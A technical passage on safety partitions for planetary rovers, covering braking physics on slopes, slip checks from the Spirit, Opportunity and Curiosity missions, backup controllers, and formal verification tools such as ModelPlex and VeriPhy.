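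### Stopping on a 20-degree slope

Suppose a rover is driving straight down a 20-degree slope on Mars at 0.2 m/s. The partition needs 0.5 seconds to react and then locks the wheels. Gravity accelerates the rover downhill at g sin θ, where θ is the slope angle and g is 3.71 m/s². Friction can slow it at up to μg cos θ, where μ, the coefficient of friction, is the largest grip the ground can provide divided by the force pressing the wheels onto it. The deceleration is the difference between the two:

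a = g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

For μ = 0.40, this gives

a = 3.71 × (0.40 × 0.9397 − 0.3420) = 0.126 m/s²

The stopping distance is then

D = vT + v²/(2a) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2²/(2 × 0.126) = 0.26 m

The same calculation for other coefficients gives:

| Coefficient of friction | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.823 m/s² | 0.12 m |
| 0.40 | 0.126 m/s² | 0.26 m |
| 0.37 | 0.021 m/s² | 1.05 m |
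| 0.36 | −0.014 m/s² | Rover never stops |

On a 20° downhill slope, a drop in the friction coefficient from 0.40 to 0.37 quadruples the stopping distance, and at 0.36 the rover can't stop at all. Below tan 20° = 0.364, it speeds up even with its wheels locked, and at 0.36 it would be moving at 0.34 m/s after ten seconds. Driving more slowly doesn't help, because even a stationary rover would start to slide. On level ground with the same coefficient, it would stop in less than 12 cm.

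A partition is unlikely to estimate the friction coefficient of unfamiliar sand to within 0.01. The slope matters just as much, since with a coefficient of 0.37, braking fails if the slope steepens from 20 to 20.3 degrees.

The calculation treats the rover as a rigid block on an even slope. It assumes that the speed stays constant until the wheels lock, and that friction is the same whether the rover is standing or sliding. It leaves out tipping and soil movement. Sand can pile up in front of a locked wheel and help stop the rover, or a loose layer can give way and carry the rover with it.

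Slip on real sand also grows gradually with the slope. SpaceNews reports tests for the Opportunity rover in which it slid an extra 25 cm for every metre it tried to drive down a 15-degree slope, and an extra 55 cm at 20 degrees. If the rover in the example slid at the 20-degree rate, it would cover nearly 16 cm during the half-second reaction time instead of 10.

### A safe set for each mode

Hobbs and colleagues define a safe set for one controller and one model of how the system moves. At least one of these changes when a rover switches from rolling to crawling, or moves from rock to sand. The rover therefore needs a separate safe set for each terrain-handling mode, which is a combination of a way of moving and an assumed kind of ground. A mode's safe set contains the states from which its backup controller can keep the rover within that mode's constraints indefinitely, under the disturbances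 expected on that ground.

The constraints themselves can differ. A rule that every wheel must carry weight, for instance, would suit ERNEST's passive mode but not its crawl.

The partition allows a mode change only if the rover's state already lies in the next mode's safe set. If the partition knows the state only approximately, every state the rover could be in must lie in that set. The earlier proof then carries over, because the rover is in the old mode's safe set before the change and in the new mode's safe set at the moment of the change, after which the new mode's proof applies. If the state fails this test, the partition refuses the change and keeps the old mode's limits and backup controller in force.

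ERNEST can hold a front wheel in the air with its roll motor. If the clutch released the axle then, the axle would swing and the wheel would drop, so the partition should keep the clutch engaged until the wheel is on the ground. The hardware enforces part of the rule for engaging the clutch. As Bouton and colleagues describe, the locking pins fit only after the roll motor has turned its frame to line up with the axle.

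A partition can refuse to release a clutch, but it can't stop the ground from changing under the rover. It has to apply the rule before the rover gets there. Suppose that on the 20-degree slope, bedrock with a coefficient of 0.60 gives way to sand with a coefficient of 0.37, and a keep-out line lies 0.5 m beyond the boundary. At 0.2 m/s, the rover needs only 0.12 m to stop on bedrock but 1.05 m on sand. It is safe right up to the boundary, and once it crosses, it can no longer stop in time. To cross safely, it has to slow down first, until

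0.5v + v²/(2 × 0.021) ≤ 0.5

which limits it to about 0.13 m/s. If the sand's coefficient were 0.36, no speed would be low enough, and the partition would have to treat the sand as a keep-out zone.

Human drivers set terrain limits by hand for Spirit and Opportunity. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies write in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that these rovers could not detect slippery sand. When the drivers were worried about a patch, they drew a keep-out zone around it. The rover repeatedly compared its position with the list of zones and halted if it came too close.

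### When the mode is unknown

Often the partition can't determine which mode's limits apply. The cautious solution is to keep a list of candidate modes and have the monitor pass a command only if the resulting state would be safe in all of them.

The partition also needs a single backup controller that works on every terrain the rover might be on. Suppose the rover should brake on bedrock but keep driving to firmer ground on loose sand. A state can be in the safe sets for both terrains and still be dangerous, because the partition can't determine which backup controller to run.

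This caution limits where the rover can drive and how fast. If the candidates on the example slope are bedrock (0.60), firm sand (0.40) and loose sand (0.37), the rover has to keep 1.05 m of clearance at full speed, even on bedrock, where 0.12 m would be enough. With only 0.26 m of clearance, it would have to slow to about 0.09 m/s. Adding sand with a coefficient of 0.36 to the list leaves no safe speed, so the rover couldn't use the slope, whatever the ground actually was.

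Curiosity's operators make a similar trade-off. Bouton and colleagues cite a rule that limits the rover to slopes below 15 degrees. *Traverse Performance Characterization for the Mars Science Laboratory Rover* (Heverly, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) describes tests on Earth with vehicles that weighed the same as the rover does on Mars. Slopes of up to 22 degrees were passable on smooth bedrock, and up to 28 degrees on some other ground. By following the rule, operators give up at least 7 degrees of slope on smooth bedrock, but they don't have to identify the ground correctly before applying it.

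The partition can shorten the list by testing the ground. If the rover locks its wheels at 0.1 m/s on the example slope, it stops in 4 cm on firm sand and in 24 cm on loose sand. Cameras can easily distinguish these distances. Maimone and colleagues report that Opportunity's visual odometry had an average error of less than 2 mm per update in one set of drives where engineers could check it. The rover has to run the test where a 24 cm slide does no harm, and the test does not measure the sand a metre further on.

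Some ground can pass a test and still give way under a rover. *Spirit Mars Rover Mission* (Arvidson, Bell and colleagues, 2010) reports that Spirit broke through a thin crust of sulfate-rich soil into loose sand. A safety partition in that area would have had to keep loose sand on its list of hazards, however firm the surface seemed.

### Mode labels and a merged network

The guarantee doesn't need a mode label from ERNEST's merged network. But unless one set of limits is good enough for every mode, the partition has to determine which limits apply, and it may need its own mode label to do that.

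The clutch sensors supply the mechanical part of the label. The terrain part is more difficult to determine, because the partition can confuse rigid and soft slopes just as the network can. But the partition can keep a history of slip and wheel forces, which may distinguish the two kinds of slope.

A different network that did report a mode could still help, provided its reports only make the partition more cautious. The partition can add loose sand to the list of candidates when the network reports it, but must not remove any candidate when the network reports bedrock. A wrong report can then delay the rover but can't make it unsafe.

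### Slip checks on Mars

A braking check deals with dangers that are seconds away. Rovers usually get stuck more slowly, as their wheels spin and dig. *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations* reports that Spirit's software could halt the rover if its tilt or suspension angles passed a preset limit, but that only visual odometry could detect slip. Each visual odometry step took about three minutes on the rover's 20 MHz processor. Using it continuously limited driving to about 10 m an hour, so drivers saved it for difficult ground.

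Opportunity was driving without it on sol 446, when it met a sand ripple that the team later called Purgatory. The rover's wheels turned far enough to cover 50 m on open ground, but the churned-up tracks were only 2 m long. The rover took 39 sols to get out, and slip was between 98.9% and 99.5% for most of that time.

After this, Opportunity's drivers limited blind driving on sand, initially to 5 m at a time. After each segment, the rover drove another 20 cm, measured its progress with visual odometry, and ended the drive if it had moved less than a set fraction of that distance. Maimone and colleagues report that these slip checks stopped several drives before the rover dug in, including on sols 501 and 603, and that driving could resume one sol later. This is good evidence that simple checks on a slow computer can prevent long delays.

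A slip check limits how far the wheels can spin in bad sand, in this case to about 5 m of wheel travel, but it doesn't keep the rover out of the sand. To guarantee that the rover can get out, engineers would need to know how fast a spinning wheel digs and how deep it can sink before the rover is stuck. In an invented example, if a wheel digs at most 3 cm per metre of wheel travel and the rover can escape from a depth of 12 cm, the checks have to be no more than 4 m of wheel travel apart. The real figures change with the soil.

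Later rovers check for slip much more often. Curiosity used visual odometry for more than 87% of its driving in its first nine years (Maimone, Patel and colleagues, *Visual Odometry Thinking While Driving*). It can still detect slip late. On sol 672, Curiosity was crossing sand ripples backwards when high motor currents triggered a check. The check found 77% slip, above the 60% limit, but by then the right front wheel had sunk more than 20 cm (Stein, Arvidson and colleagues, 2014, *Mars Rover Curiosity Traverses of Sand Ripples*).

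Stein and colleagues traced the slip to a combination of the soil, the shape of the ripples and the angle at which the rover met them. When ripples are about as far apart as the rover is long, the leading wheels can carry very little weight while the trailing wheels sink deeply. This can happen on nearly level ground, where a slope limit gives no protection.

The right slip limit also depends on the rover's mode of locomotion. On the 20-degree slope of dry sand, ERNEST's slip was 82% with its passive suspension and 43% when crawling, so a limit of 60% would have stopped it in the first mode but not the second. Bouton and colleagues averaged the crawl's slip over a full gait cycle. A monitor that measured progress over only part of a cycle might stop a crawl that was working well.

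Visual odometry sometimes fails or gives a wrong estimate. It found a solution in 97% of evaluated steps on Spirit and 95% on Opportunity. On two sols, it gave Opportunity unreasonable positions because the features it tracked were too close together. On sol 235, it tracked the rover's shadow instead of the ground and produced a wrong estimate while the rover was moving forward.

From February 2005, the flight software provided some protection against this by letting drivers limit how far an update could move the rover's estimated position or change its estimated roll, pitch or yaw. The software rejected any update outside these limits, and drivers could also set how many failed updates to tolerate. A safety partition would need similar checks. Visual odometry is least reliable on some of the ground where slip matters most, because sand often has so few visible features that Opportunity had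 to track its own wheel marks.

### A wheel in the air

All these checks use the same backup controller, which stops the rover and waits for instructions from Earth. This has worked well for rovers whose six wheels normally stay on the ground. But the partition might have to stop a rover like ERNEST halfway up a step, with one wheel in the air.

ERNEST's motors have brakes that need power to release, so the joints lock if the power fails. The rover then stands on three wheels, and it stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the triangle between them. This may be safe for days on solid rock. But if a rock shifts or sand gives way under a wheel, the rover can tip, and it can't respond with its joints locked.

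A better backup controller would stop the wheels and then lower the raised one. The front wheels are 80 cm apart, so raising one 20 cm above the other tilts the axle by about 14.5 degrees. Levelling it takes about 1.5 seconds at 10 degrees a second, the roll joint's top speed in the tests. Engineers would also have to check that the clutch pins stay in place during a power failure, because the solenoids that engage them need power.

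Lowering the wheel works only if there is suitable ground beneath it. Early in the climb, the wheel can return to where it started. Once it is over the edge, setting it down on top is probably safer. The monitor should therefore allow a lift only if the backup controller can get all four wheels onto firm ground from every point of the movement. This requires a verified controller that can do part of a climb, which is much harder to build than one that only brakes.

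### Sinking and sliding

In sinking sand, stopping is the right first response, because a wheel that isn't turning doesn't dig. The rover may be stuck, but its situation usually isn't getting worse. A second stage could try to back out along the rover's own tracks, with a slip check after every short movement. At Purgatory, the team had Opportunity turn its wheels by 2 m at a time and then measure its motion. The rover continued if it had barely moved, but stopped if it had clearly moved or if visual odometry failed, so that people could look at the ground. It broke free on sol 484, when visual odometry failed three times because the rover had moved too far to match the images.

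Sliding is different because the rover keeps moving with its wheels locked. Spirit once measured 125% slip while trying to climb a slope of more than 25 degrees, so it was going backwards while its wheels drove forwards. Opportunity had a similar problem on a sandy slope of 17 to 20 degrees above Wopmay, a rock 1.5 m long. From sol 249 to sol 265, it kept slipping towards the rock as it tried to drive around it. A keep-out zone halted several drives in time, and braking worked there apparently because the rover held its place once its wheels stopped.

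Where the ground is too slippery for that, a backup controller can only control where the slide ends. Suppose the rover in the first example slides 5 m down sand with a coefficient of 0.36 and reaches level ground with the same coefficient. It arrives at 0.42 m/s and stops within 7 cm. If the level ground is clear, the slide is harmless. The backup controller should therefore keep the wheels rolling rather than lock them, so that the rover can still steer towards clear, level ground. The safe set for such a slope contains only states with clear ground at the bottom, and the partition has to check that the ground is clear before the rover starts down.

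### Spirit's last winter

Spirit's loss shows that a stationary rover can be in danger even when the ground holds. Its right front wheel had failed, making soft slopes hard to climb. In April 2009 the rover broke through the crust at a site called Troy. *A Dynamic Model for Assessing Rover Mobility* (Arvidson, 2010) reports slip of 95 to 98%, with four of the six wheels partly or almost completely buried. Images of the underside suggested that the body might also be resting on a rock.

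Spirit could still do science where it sank, but it couldn't get enough sunlight to keep the mission going. The rover leaned almost 5 degrees to the south, and the winter sun crosses low in the northern sky, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Has Uncertain Future as Sixth Anniversary Nears*. Improving the tilt by even a few degrees might have provided enough power to communicate every few days, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Spirit Starts a New Chapter*. The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reports that Spirit's last message came on 22 March 2010 and that JPL gave up after sending more than 1,300 commands.

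Spirit had survived its previous winter by parking on a north-facing slope, which tilted its solar panels towards the sun. A safe place for a solar-powered rover to stop can therefore depend on the season. To protect the rover from losing power in winter, a backup controller has to drive it to a suitable slope beforehand. That takes days or weeks, so the task is better suited to mission planners than to a partition that acts every half-second. The partition could still help by keeping the rover off ground that might trap it far from any such slope.

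### Waiting in a shadowed crater

On the Moon, the same problem can develop within hours. Some craters near the lunar poles never receive sunlight. A solar-powered rover that stops in one keeps using its battery to run its computer and heaters, and it can't recharge until it leaves. Bouton and colleagues write that stopping in these regions could lose the mission.

The battery charge is part of the rover's state, so a parked rover can drift out of the safe set without moving. Let P be the power the rover uses while driving, d the distance to sunlight, v the speed at which its wheels turn and s the slip. Driving out takes

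E = Pd/(v(1 − s))

Suppose the rover is 500 m from sunlight with 1,000 watt-hours left. It uses 200 watts while driving and 100 watts while parked, and its wheels turn at 0.1 m/s. These figures are invented.

| Slip on the way out | Energy needed | Longest safe wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 347 Wh | 6.5 hours |
| 60% | 694 Wh | 3.1 hours |
| 80% | 1,389 Wh | None, because the rover can't get out |

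If slip could reach 60%, the partition has to start driving the rover out within about three hours, even if nobody on Earth has replied. If slip could reach 80%, the rover should never have driven that far in. *Analysis of Angle of Attack for Efficient Slope Ascent by Rovers* (Inotsume, 2015) also links slip to energy, noting that slip will hamper rovers in polar craters and that limited energy forces them to look for efficient routes.

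The backup controller here has to drive to sunlight, which is a serious problem for a rover like ERNEST, whose network can get it up sandy slopes that it can't climb with passive suspension. If the verified backup controller can only roll, the partition has to forbid the rover from descending any slope that it would need the network to climb back up. The rover would then lose much of the network's benefit in the craters it might be built to explore.

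A fixed crawling gait, written in advance, might be a reasonable compromise, but engineers would still have to show that it can climb the sand in that crater, which nobody has driven on.

### Deadlines and return paths in simulation

Two 2026 papers use simulated Mars rovers to study how a controller can respect time limits and avoid places it can't return from.

In *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a planner for rules that involve time, and give returning to base before the battery dies as an example. Signal temporal logic is a notation for combining conditions such as "always stay out of this circle" and "reach that circle within ten seconds".

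The planner turns each deadline into a limit that tightens as time passes. In the paper's simplest example, a point starts at x = −2 and must reach x = 0 within five seconds. The planner requires x ≥ t − 5, where t is the time in seconds, so the minimum allowed position rises from −5 at the start to 0 at the deadline. For a rover in a shadowed crater, the limit could be the greatest distance from sunlight that the remaining charge allows.

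At each step, the planner simulates many random variations of its current plan and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. Then, like a safety filter, it changes the result as little as possible to satisfy an approximate version of the limit.

Zhao and colleagues tested the new planner on four cases with 20 trials each. In one case, the goal given to the planner conflicted with the safety rule, and the rover still obeyed the rule in every trial. In the hardest case, the rover had to avoid 13 obstacles and arrive between the ninth and tenth second. The new planner succeeded in every trial, whereas four other methods succeeded in 0 to 60%.

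These results are encouraging, but the tests were much simpler than driving a rover on sand. None of the four cases includes a battery, and the simulated rovers follow simple equations without slip. Because of the approximation, the planner can't guarantee safety. In one trial it found no permitted command, and Zhao and colleagues left that trial out of the 100% success rate. A real rover would need a backup controller in that situation. The hardest case also took a laptop 17.9 seconds to compute ten seconds of driving.

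Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, divided part of a HiRISE elevation model of Mars into a 40 by 40 grid and labelled every cell steeper than 29 degrees unsafe. The unsafe cells made up a sixth of the grid. The simulated rover didn't know the slopes in advance. It started in cells known to be safe and took noisy measurements as it moved.

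To judge cells it hasn't visited, the algorithm assumes a maximum rate at which the slope can change. In these tests, the tangent of the slope angle could change by at most 0.08 per cell. Suppose measurements show that a cell's slope is at most 21.8 degrees (a tangent of 0.40). The tangent one cell away is then at most 0.48 (25.6 degrees), so that cell is safe. Two cells away, it could be 0.56 (29.2 degrees), so the rover needs more measurements before entering that cell.

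The algorithm also requires a safe path into each new cell and a safe path back. Murali and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, the rover avoids all unsafe cells with at least a chosen probability, which was 95% in their tests. Their algorithm entered no unsafe cells, while an earlier method entered one. Their algorithm also finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for the earlier method, which matters on a slow flight computer.

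Requiring a path back is the most useful idea here, because it rules out places where the rover could stop but never leave. The limit of 29 degrees is much less convincing, because in the simple friction model a rover needs a coefficient of at least 0.55 to stop on such a slope. The simulated rover also always reaches the cell it aims for, uphill or downhill. But in the Opportunity tests that SpaceNews reports, a rover climbing a 20-degree slope moved only 10 cm for every metre it tried to drive. The algorithm would count the bottom of that slope as a place the rover can return from.

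## Checking the safety partition and its assumptions

A safety partition spares engineers from proving that the network is safe, but they have to prove other things instead. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe this change for a neural network that controls an aircraft. Without run-time assurance, engineers have to verify the controller and the vehicle thoroughly enough to conclude that the two are safe together. With it, they can verify simpler properties of both, but they also have to verify the partition. For a rover, the remaining work has five parts:

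| Part | What engineers have to show | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Staying within the limits prevents the harm | A tilt limit doesn't cover sinking |
| Model of rover and soil | The rover's motion stays within the predicted bounds | Locked wheels slide further than the model allows |
| Sensors | Measurements stay within a stated error | Dust on a lens hides a rock |
| Code | The program calculates what the proof assumes | A number becomes too large for its memory |
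| Interfaces | Connected parts agree on units, timing and directions | The monitor treats degrees as radians |

Mathematical proof works well for checking the code and parts of the interfaces, but it is much less useful for the requirements and the assumptions about soil and sensors, where most of the risk probably lies.

### Turning "do not tip over" into a tilt limit

A monitor can't check a requirement such as "do not tip over" until engineers turn it into something measurable. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) does this for a two-wheeled Segway by requiring its body to stay within 15 degrees of a set angle.

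Take an invented rover whose left and right wheels are 80 cm apart and whose centre of mass is midway between them, 50 cm above the ground. On a side slope, it tips when its centre of mass passes beyond the downhill wheels, which happens at

arctan(0.40/0.50) = 38.7°

If extending the robotic arm moves the centre of mass 5 cm downhill, the tipping angle falls to arctan(0.35/0.50) = 35.0°. If a downhill wheel could also break through a crust and drop 10 cm, the rover would tilt by another arcsin(0.10/0.80) = 7.2°. That leaves 27.8°, so the engineers set the limit at 27°. With a tilt sensor that can be wrong by 1°, the monitor must reject any command that could bring the measured tilt above 26°.

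This calculation treats the drop as slow. A real rover would gain momentum as it fell and could tip at a smaller angle, so the engineers would need to test or simulate the drop.

A worse error arises if the rover can lift a wheel, as ERNEST does. The remaining three wheels form a triangle, and a centre of mass in the middle of the rover lies exactly on its edge, so the rover could tip on level ground. It has to shift its weight before lifting the wheel, and the monitor has to check the position of the centre of mass as well as the tilt. A proof that the rover's tilt never exceeds 27° would still be correct, but it wouldn't rule out tipping.

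The tilt limit also leaves out other kinds of harm. In the earlier invented example, spinning wheels could dig too deep for the rover to escape after 4 m of wheel travel. If all four wheels dig equally on level ground, its tilt stays at zero throughout. Sharp rocks can likewise puncture a wheel while the rover is almost level, as they have on Curiosity. Each harm needs its own limit:

| Harm | Possible limit | What the limit still misses |
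|---|---|---|
| Tipping | Tilt of 27° with all wheels on the ground | A lifted wheel |
| Sinking | At most 4 m of wheel travel between slip checks | Soil in which wheels dig faster than assumed |
| Wheel damage | A maximum force on each wheel | Sharp points and gradual metal fatigue |

No calculation can show that such a list is complete. Rowanhill and colleagues' evidence for a correct safety limit consists of a written specification, peer review and an authority's sign-off, all of which depend on people noticing what is missing. Reviewers who have driven rovers would help, as would checking the list against every past case in which a rover got stuck or was damaged.

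Engineers should also avoid choosing a limit because the network can meet it. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes simulated tests of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Almost no runs passed when the aircraft was allowed to stray 30 feet from the centre line, about half passed at 40 feet, and all passed when the limit was very large. But a very large limit could let the aircraft leave the runway, so the width of the runway has to determine the limit, even if the network then fails more often.

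### How position error enlarges a keep-out zone

If a rover's position could be wrong by some distance, the partition has to extend every keep-out zone by that distance in all directions. Suppose the error grows by 2% of the distance driven since engineers last corrected the position. After 50 m the error is 1 m, so a circular zone with a radius of 3 m needs a radius of 4 m, which increases its area from 28 to 50 square metres.

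A gap between two zones shrinks twice as fast as each zone grows, because both sides close in. A rover 1 m wide has 4 m to spare in a gap of 5 m. After 100 m of driving, each zone has grown by 2 m, which uses up the spare 4 m, so the partition has to treat the gap as closed. This applies to zones that people draw on a map. If the rover measures a rock directly, only the error in that measurement matters, and that error doesn't build up over the drive.

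The direction of the error also matters. In one simulation in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), the error always made the system appear further inside the safe set than it was. A filter with an ordinary barrier condition failed to keep the system within its limit, but adding two terms to account for the error kept it safe.

### Measurement-robust barrier functions

The earlier barrier condition lets the safety margin h shrink quickly while it is large and more slowly as it runs out. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapt it for a system that knows its state only approximately. In slightly simplified notation, a command u has to satisfy

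(rate of change of h under u) − ε(A + B|u|) ≥ −αh

The filter calculates h and its rate of change from the estimated state. ε is the largest error assumed in that estimate, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. A and B measure how much an error in the estimate could affect the calculation. Dean and colleagues prove that commands satisfying the condition keep the system safe as long as the real error never exceeds ε.

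Suppose a rover can stop almost instantly, so that h is its distance from a keep-out line. If α = 1 per second, then A = 1 and B = 0, and the condition limits the rover's speed towards the line in metres per second to the measured distance in metres minus ε. At a measured distance of 15 cm with an error of up to 5 cm, the rover may drive at up to 10 cm/s instead of 15. With an error of up to 20 cm, the rover may already be 5 cm past the line. The condition then requires it to reverse at at least 5 cm/s, which leaves no permitted command if the rover can't reverse.

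Sometimes even reversing doesn't help. Suppose the rover is sliding sideways towards the line and has time to drive forwards or backwards but not to turn. It measures its heading as 3 degrees away from the line, with an error of up to 5 degrees. Its real heading could be anywhere from 8 degrees away from the line to 2 degrees towards it, so driving in either direction might bring it closer. If it has no room left to slide, no command is certain to be safe, even with more powerful motors.

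According to Dean and colleagues, engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition, with a large penalty, when no command satisfies it. The filter then always returns a command, but the guarantee doesn't cover commands that violate the condition. A rover's partition should treat any such violation as a failure and keep the rover well away from states where one could occur. In practice, the rover has to stop and improve its position estimate before the error becomes too large.

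In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the method with backup sets and demonstrated it on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. This shows the method can work with a sensor like a rover's, although a laboratory floor provides far better footing than planetary terrain.

### Faults shared by the network and the monitor

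A bound on the error does not help if a sensor misses a rock completely. If a camera map leaves out one dangerous rock in 1,000, a monitor that shares the network's map does not protect the rover from that rock, although it still catches the network's bad decisions about rocks that are on the map.

If the monitor has its own distance sensor that misses one rock in 100, and this sensor and the camera fail independently, both miss only one rock in 100,000. But if dust that blinds both sensors causes a tenth of the camera's failures, both miss about one in 9,200. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from the dust, so a more accurate second sensor would barely reduce it. Engineers should therefore choose a second sensor that fails for different reasons than the camera, even if it is less accurate overall.

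He and colleagues give dirt or an insect on the camera lens as an example of a failure. Their monitor can receive signals from the network as well as reliable outside data, such as readings from redundant sensors. On a rover, a tilt sensor, joint sensors and force sensors in the wheels would keep working if the lens were dirty. They can detect that a wheel has started to climb a rock, but not that there is a rock several metres ahead.

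Simple sensors also have faults. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested a small robot whose laser sensor measured distance to within 3 cm but detected obstacles only about 94% of the time against a white background. Repeated readings help if the misses are random, but not if a particular rock reflects too little light.

The network and the monitor can depend on the same false assumption even when they share no sensors. If engineers set the monitor's limits using the simulator used to train ERNEST's network, neither will account for ruts, because the simulated soil keeps its shape.

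### A simulated Curiosity verified in parts

No single verification tool suits every part of a rover, so *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) uses several on a simulation of Curiosity. The paper adds an agent to the simulation, a program that makes high-level decisions without human input. The agent sends the rover around a set of waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and should keep the arm and mast closed in strong wind.

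| Component | Tool | Example of a property checked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making agent | AJPF, a model checker for agent programs | After choosing to move to waypoint A, the agent eventually believes it is at A |
| Link between the agent and its surroundings | Dafny, a program verifier | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | A request to the arm eventually receives a result |
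| Assumptions about wind and radiation | ROSMonitoring, which checks messages during operation | Wind and radiation readings are positive, and low readings count as fine |

The team also ran the whole system in the Gazebo simulator. They didn't verify the C++ and Python code directly because they considered this infeasible at the time. The run-time monitors partly make up for this by checking whether the running system satisfies the assumptions of the Dafny model.

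The choice of tools is sensible, and the message checks address interface errors that tests of single components can easily miss. But the results show little about how the rover drives. The agent can believe it has reached A when the rover hasn't, so a rover with spinning wheels and a faulty position estimate could satisfy the same property. None of the four tools checked wheel contact or soil, and the agent follows written rules rather than a neural network. Cardoso and colleagues also left linking the separate results for future work. Without those links, each component can pass its own check while the rover still fails because two components make different assumptions.

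### Monitors generated from a proof

If engineers prove a model safe and then write the monitor by hand, they can make a mistake in between. ModelPlex avoids this by generating the monitor from the proof. VeriPhy then carries the proof all the way to the program that runs on the computer. Bohrer and colleagues describe the process for a robot driving towards an obstacle:

1. Engineers describe the controller and the robot's motion in differential dynamic logic, a notation that combines program steps with equations of motion. They prove the model safe with a proof assistant called KeYmaera X.
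2. ModelPlex generates a controller monitor, which checks each command, and a plant monitor, which checks whether the robot's surroundings and motion still fit the model. It combines them with a verified backup controller.
3. VeriPhy replaces exact numbers with ranges of 32-bit integers. If a range is too wide to determine whether a command is safe, the backup controller runs.
4. A verified compiler called CakeML translates the result into machine code.

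Let d be the distance to the obstacle, V the robot's top speed and T the longest time between two checks. The controller monitor allows any speed from 0 to V if d ≥ TV, and otherwise only allows the robot to stop. With V = 25 cm/s and T = 0.22 seconds, the robot may move only if the obstacle is at least 5.5 cm away. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, so Bohrer and colleagues subtracted its real stopping distance of about 2.5 cm from the sensor reading.

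The team tested this on a GoPiGo3, a small robot that runs on a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle, and in some runs a deliberately faulty controller accelerated to top speed near the end. The backup controller took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it.

The chain of proofs still depends on unproved components. Bohrer and colleagues list the cores of two other proof assistants (about 12,000 lines of code), a small program that reads the proofs, and the software that solves the arithmetic. The sensor and motor drivers must also work correctly, and the network's memory must be kept separate from the monitor's, which a hypervisor could do. This is little to trust compared with an entire neural-network framework, and it makes the code the best-supported part of the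 argument.

ModelPlex's formulas can also help verify a network in advance. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes how to check that every input within the proved safe region leads to an output that the controller monitor would accept. A successful check would prove the network safe for unlimited time within the model. For a network as large as ERNEST's, however, the check faces the same scaling problems as any direct verification.

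### Detecting that the model is wrong

An ordinary Simplex monitor checks only whether the controller's commands are safe. ModelPlex also checks whether the machine's behaviour still fits the model, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains.

In the obstacle example, the plant monitor requires d ≥ v(T − t) at time t after a command to drive at speed v. If the robot starts 5.5 cm away at 25 cm/s, at least 3 cm should remain after 0.1 seconds. If the reading is 2 cm, the monitor can raise an alarm, but it can't determine whether the obstacle has moved, the robot has gone too fast or the sensor is wrong.

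This check detects only departures from the model that use up the safety margin. If the robot starts 50 cm away and 40 cm remain after 0.1 seconds, the gap has shrunk four times as much as expected, but the monitor raises no alarm because plenty of room remains. This tolerance avoids false alarms, since real sensor readings never match a model exactly. A rover might need a stricter check, because unexpected movement on open ground could be an early warning of loose soil.

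Sensor error and wheel slip make detection harder. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) generate monitors for systems with imprecise sensors and motors that don't produce exactly the commanded motion, for example because of wheel slip. The monitor raises an alarm if no combination of permitted errors could explain the observations.

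Suppose a rover's wheels would carry it 10 cm in half a second without slip, and the model allows up to 25% slip, so the rover should travel at least 7.5 cm. If each position measurement can be wrong by up to 1 cm, the measured distance can be wrong by up to 2 cm. The monitor therefore has to accept any measured distance down to 5.5 cm. A measured distance of 4 cm triggers the alarm. But if the rover travels 4 cm (60% slip) and the measurement is 2 cm too high, the measured distance is 6 cm and the monitor misses the slip. Measuring over a longer distance makes the check more sensitive but delays it.

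An alarm doesn't always leave time to recover. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish between a bad command, which the partition can discard before it reaches the motors, and a wrong model, which shows up only after the physical system has departed from it. They prove that the backup controller would have kept the system safe if it had started when the departure began, but a real monitor can't go back to that moment. In VeriPhy, an alarm from the plant monitor ends the verified control loop and hands control to recovery software that has no guarantee.

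On the earlier 20-degree slope, the partition's model assumes a friction coefficient of 0.40, and the partition locks the wheels when the rover is moving at 0.2 m/s. If the coefficient is really 0.36, the rover slides 10 cm in the first half-second, which is less than 2 cm further than predicted and could be measurement error. After a full second it has slid 21 cm instead of 14, enough for the monitor to detect that the model is wrong. By then the rover is sliding with its wheels already locked, and the monitor cannot increase the friction. For dangers like this, the model has to allow for the worst ground in advance.

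### Following waypoints within a tolerance

The obstacle example involves only one direction of travel. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to vehicles that accelerate and steer along curves. Its model widens each path into a band, so the vehicle doesn't have to follow the ideal curve exactly. The proofs show that the vehicle obeys the speed limits when it reaches each waypoint and that, under some simple conditions, it can always still get there. The safety proof took 279 manual steps and the proof of progress took 589, but engineers can reuse both for similar vehicles by changing the parameters.

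The team tested the monitors on a simulated car with a tolerance of 1 m. There were no safety violations, but the plant monitor often raised an alarm:

| Course | Slowest proportional-derivative controller | Controller that steers only hard left or hard right | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns at medium speed | 8.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns at low speed | 4.0% | 18.6% | 21.1% |
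| Wide curves at high speed | 66% | Couldn't follow the course | 48% |

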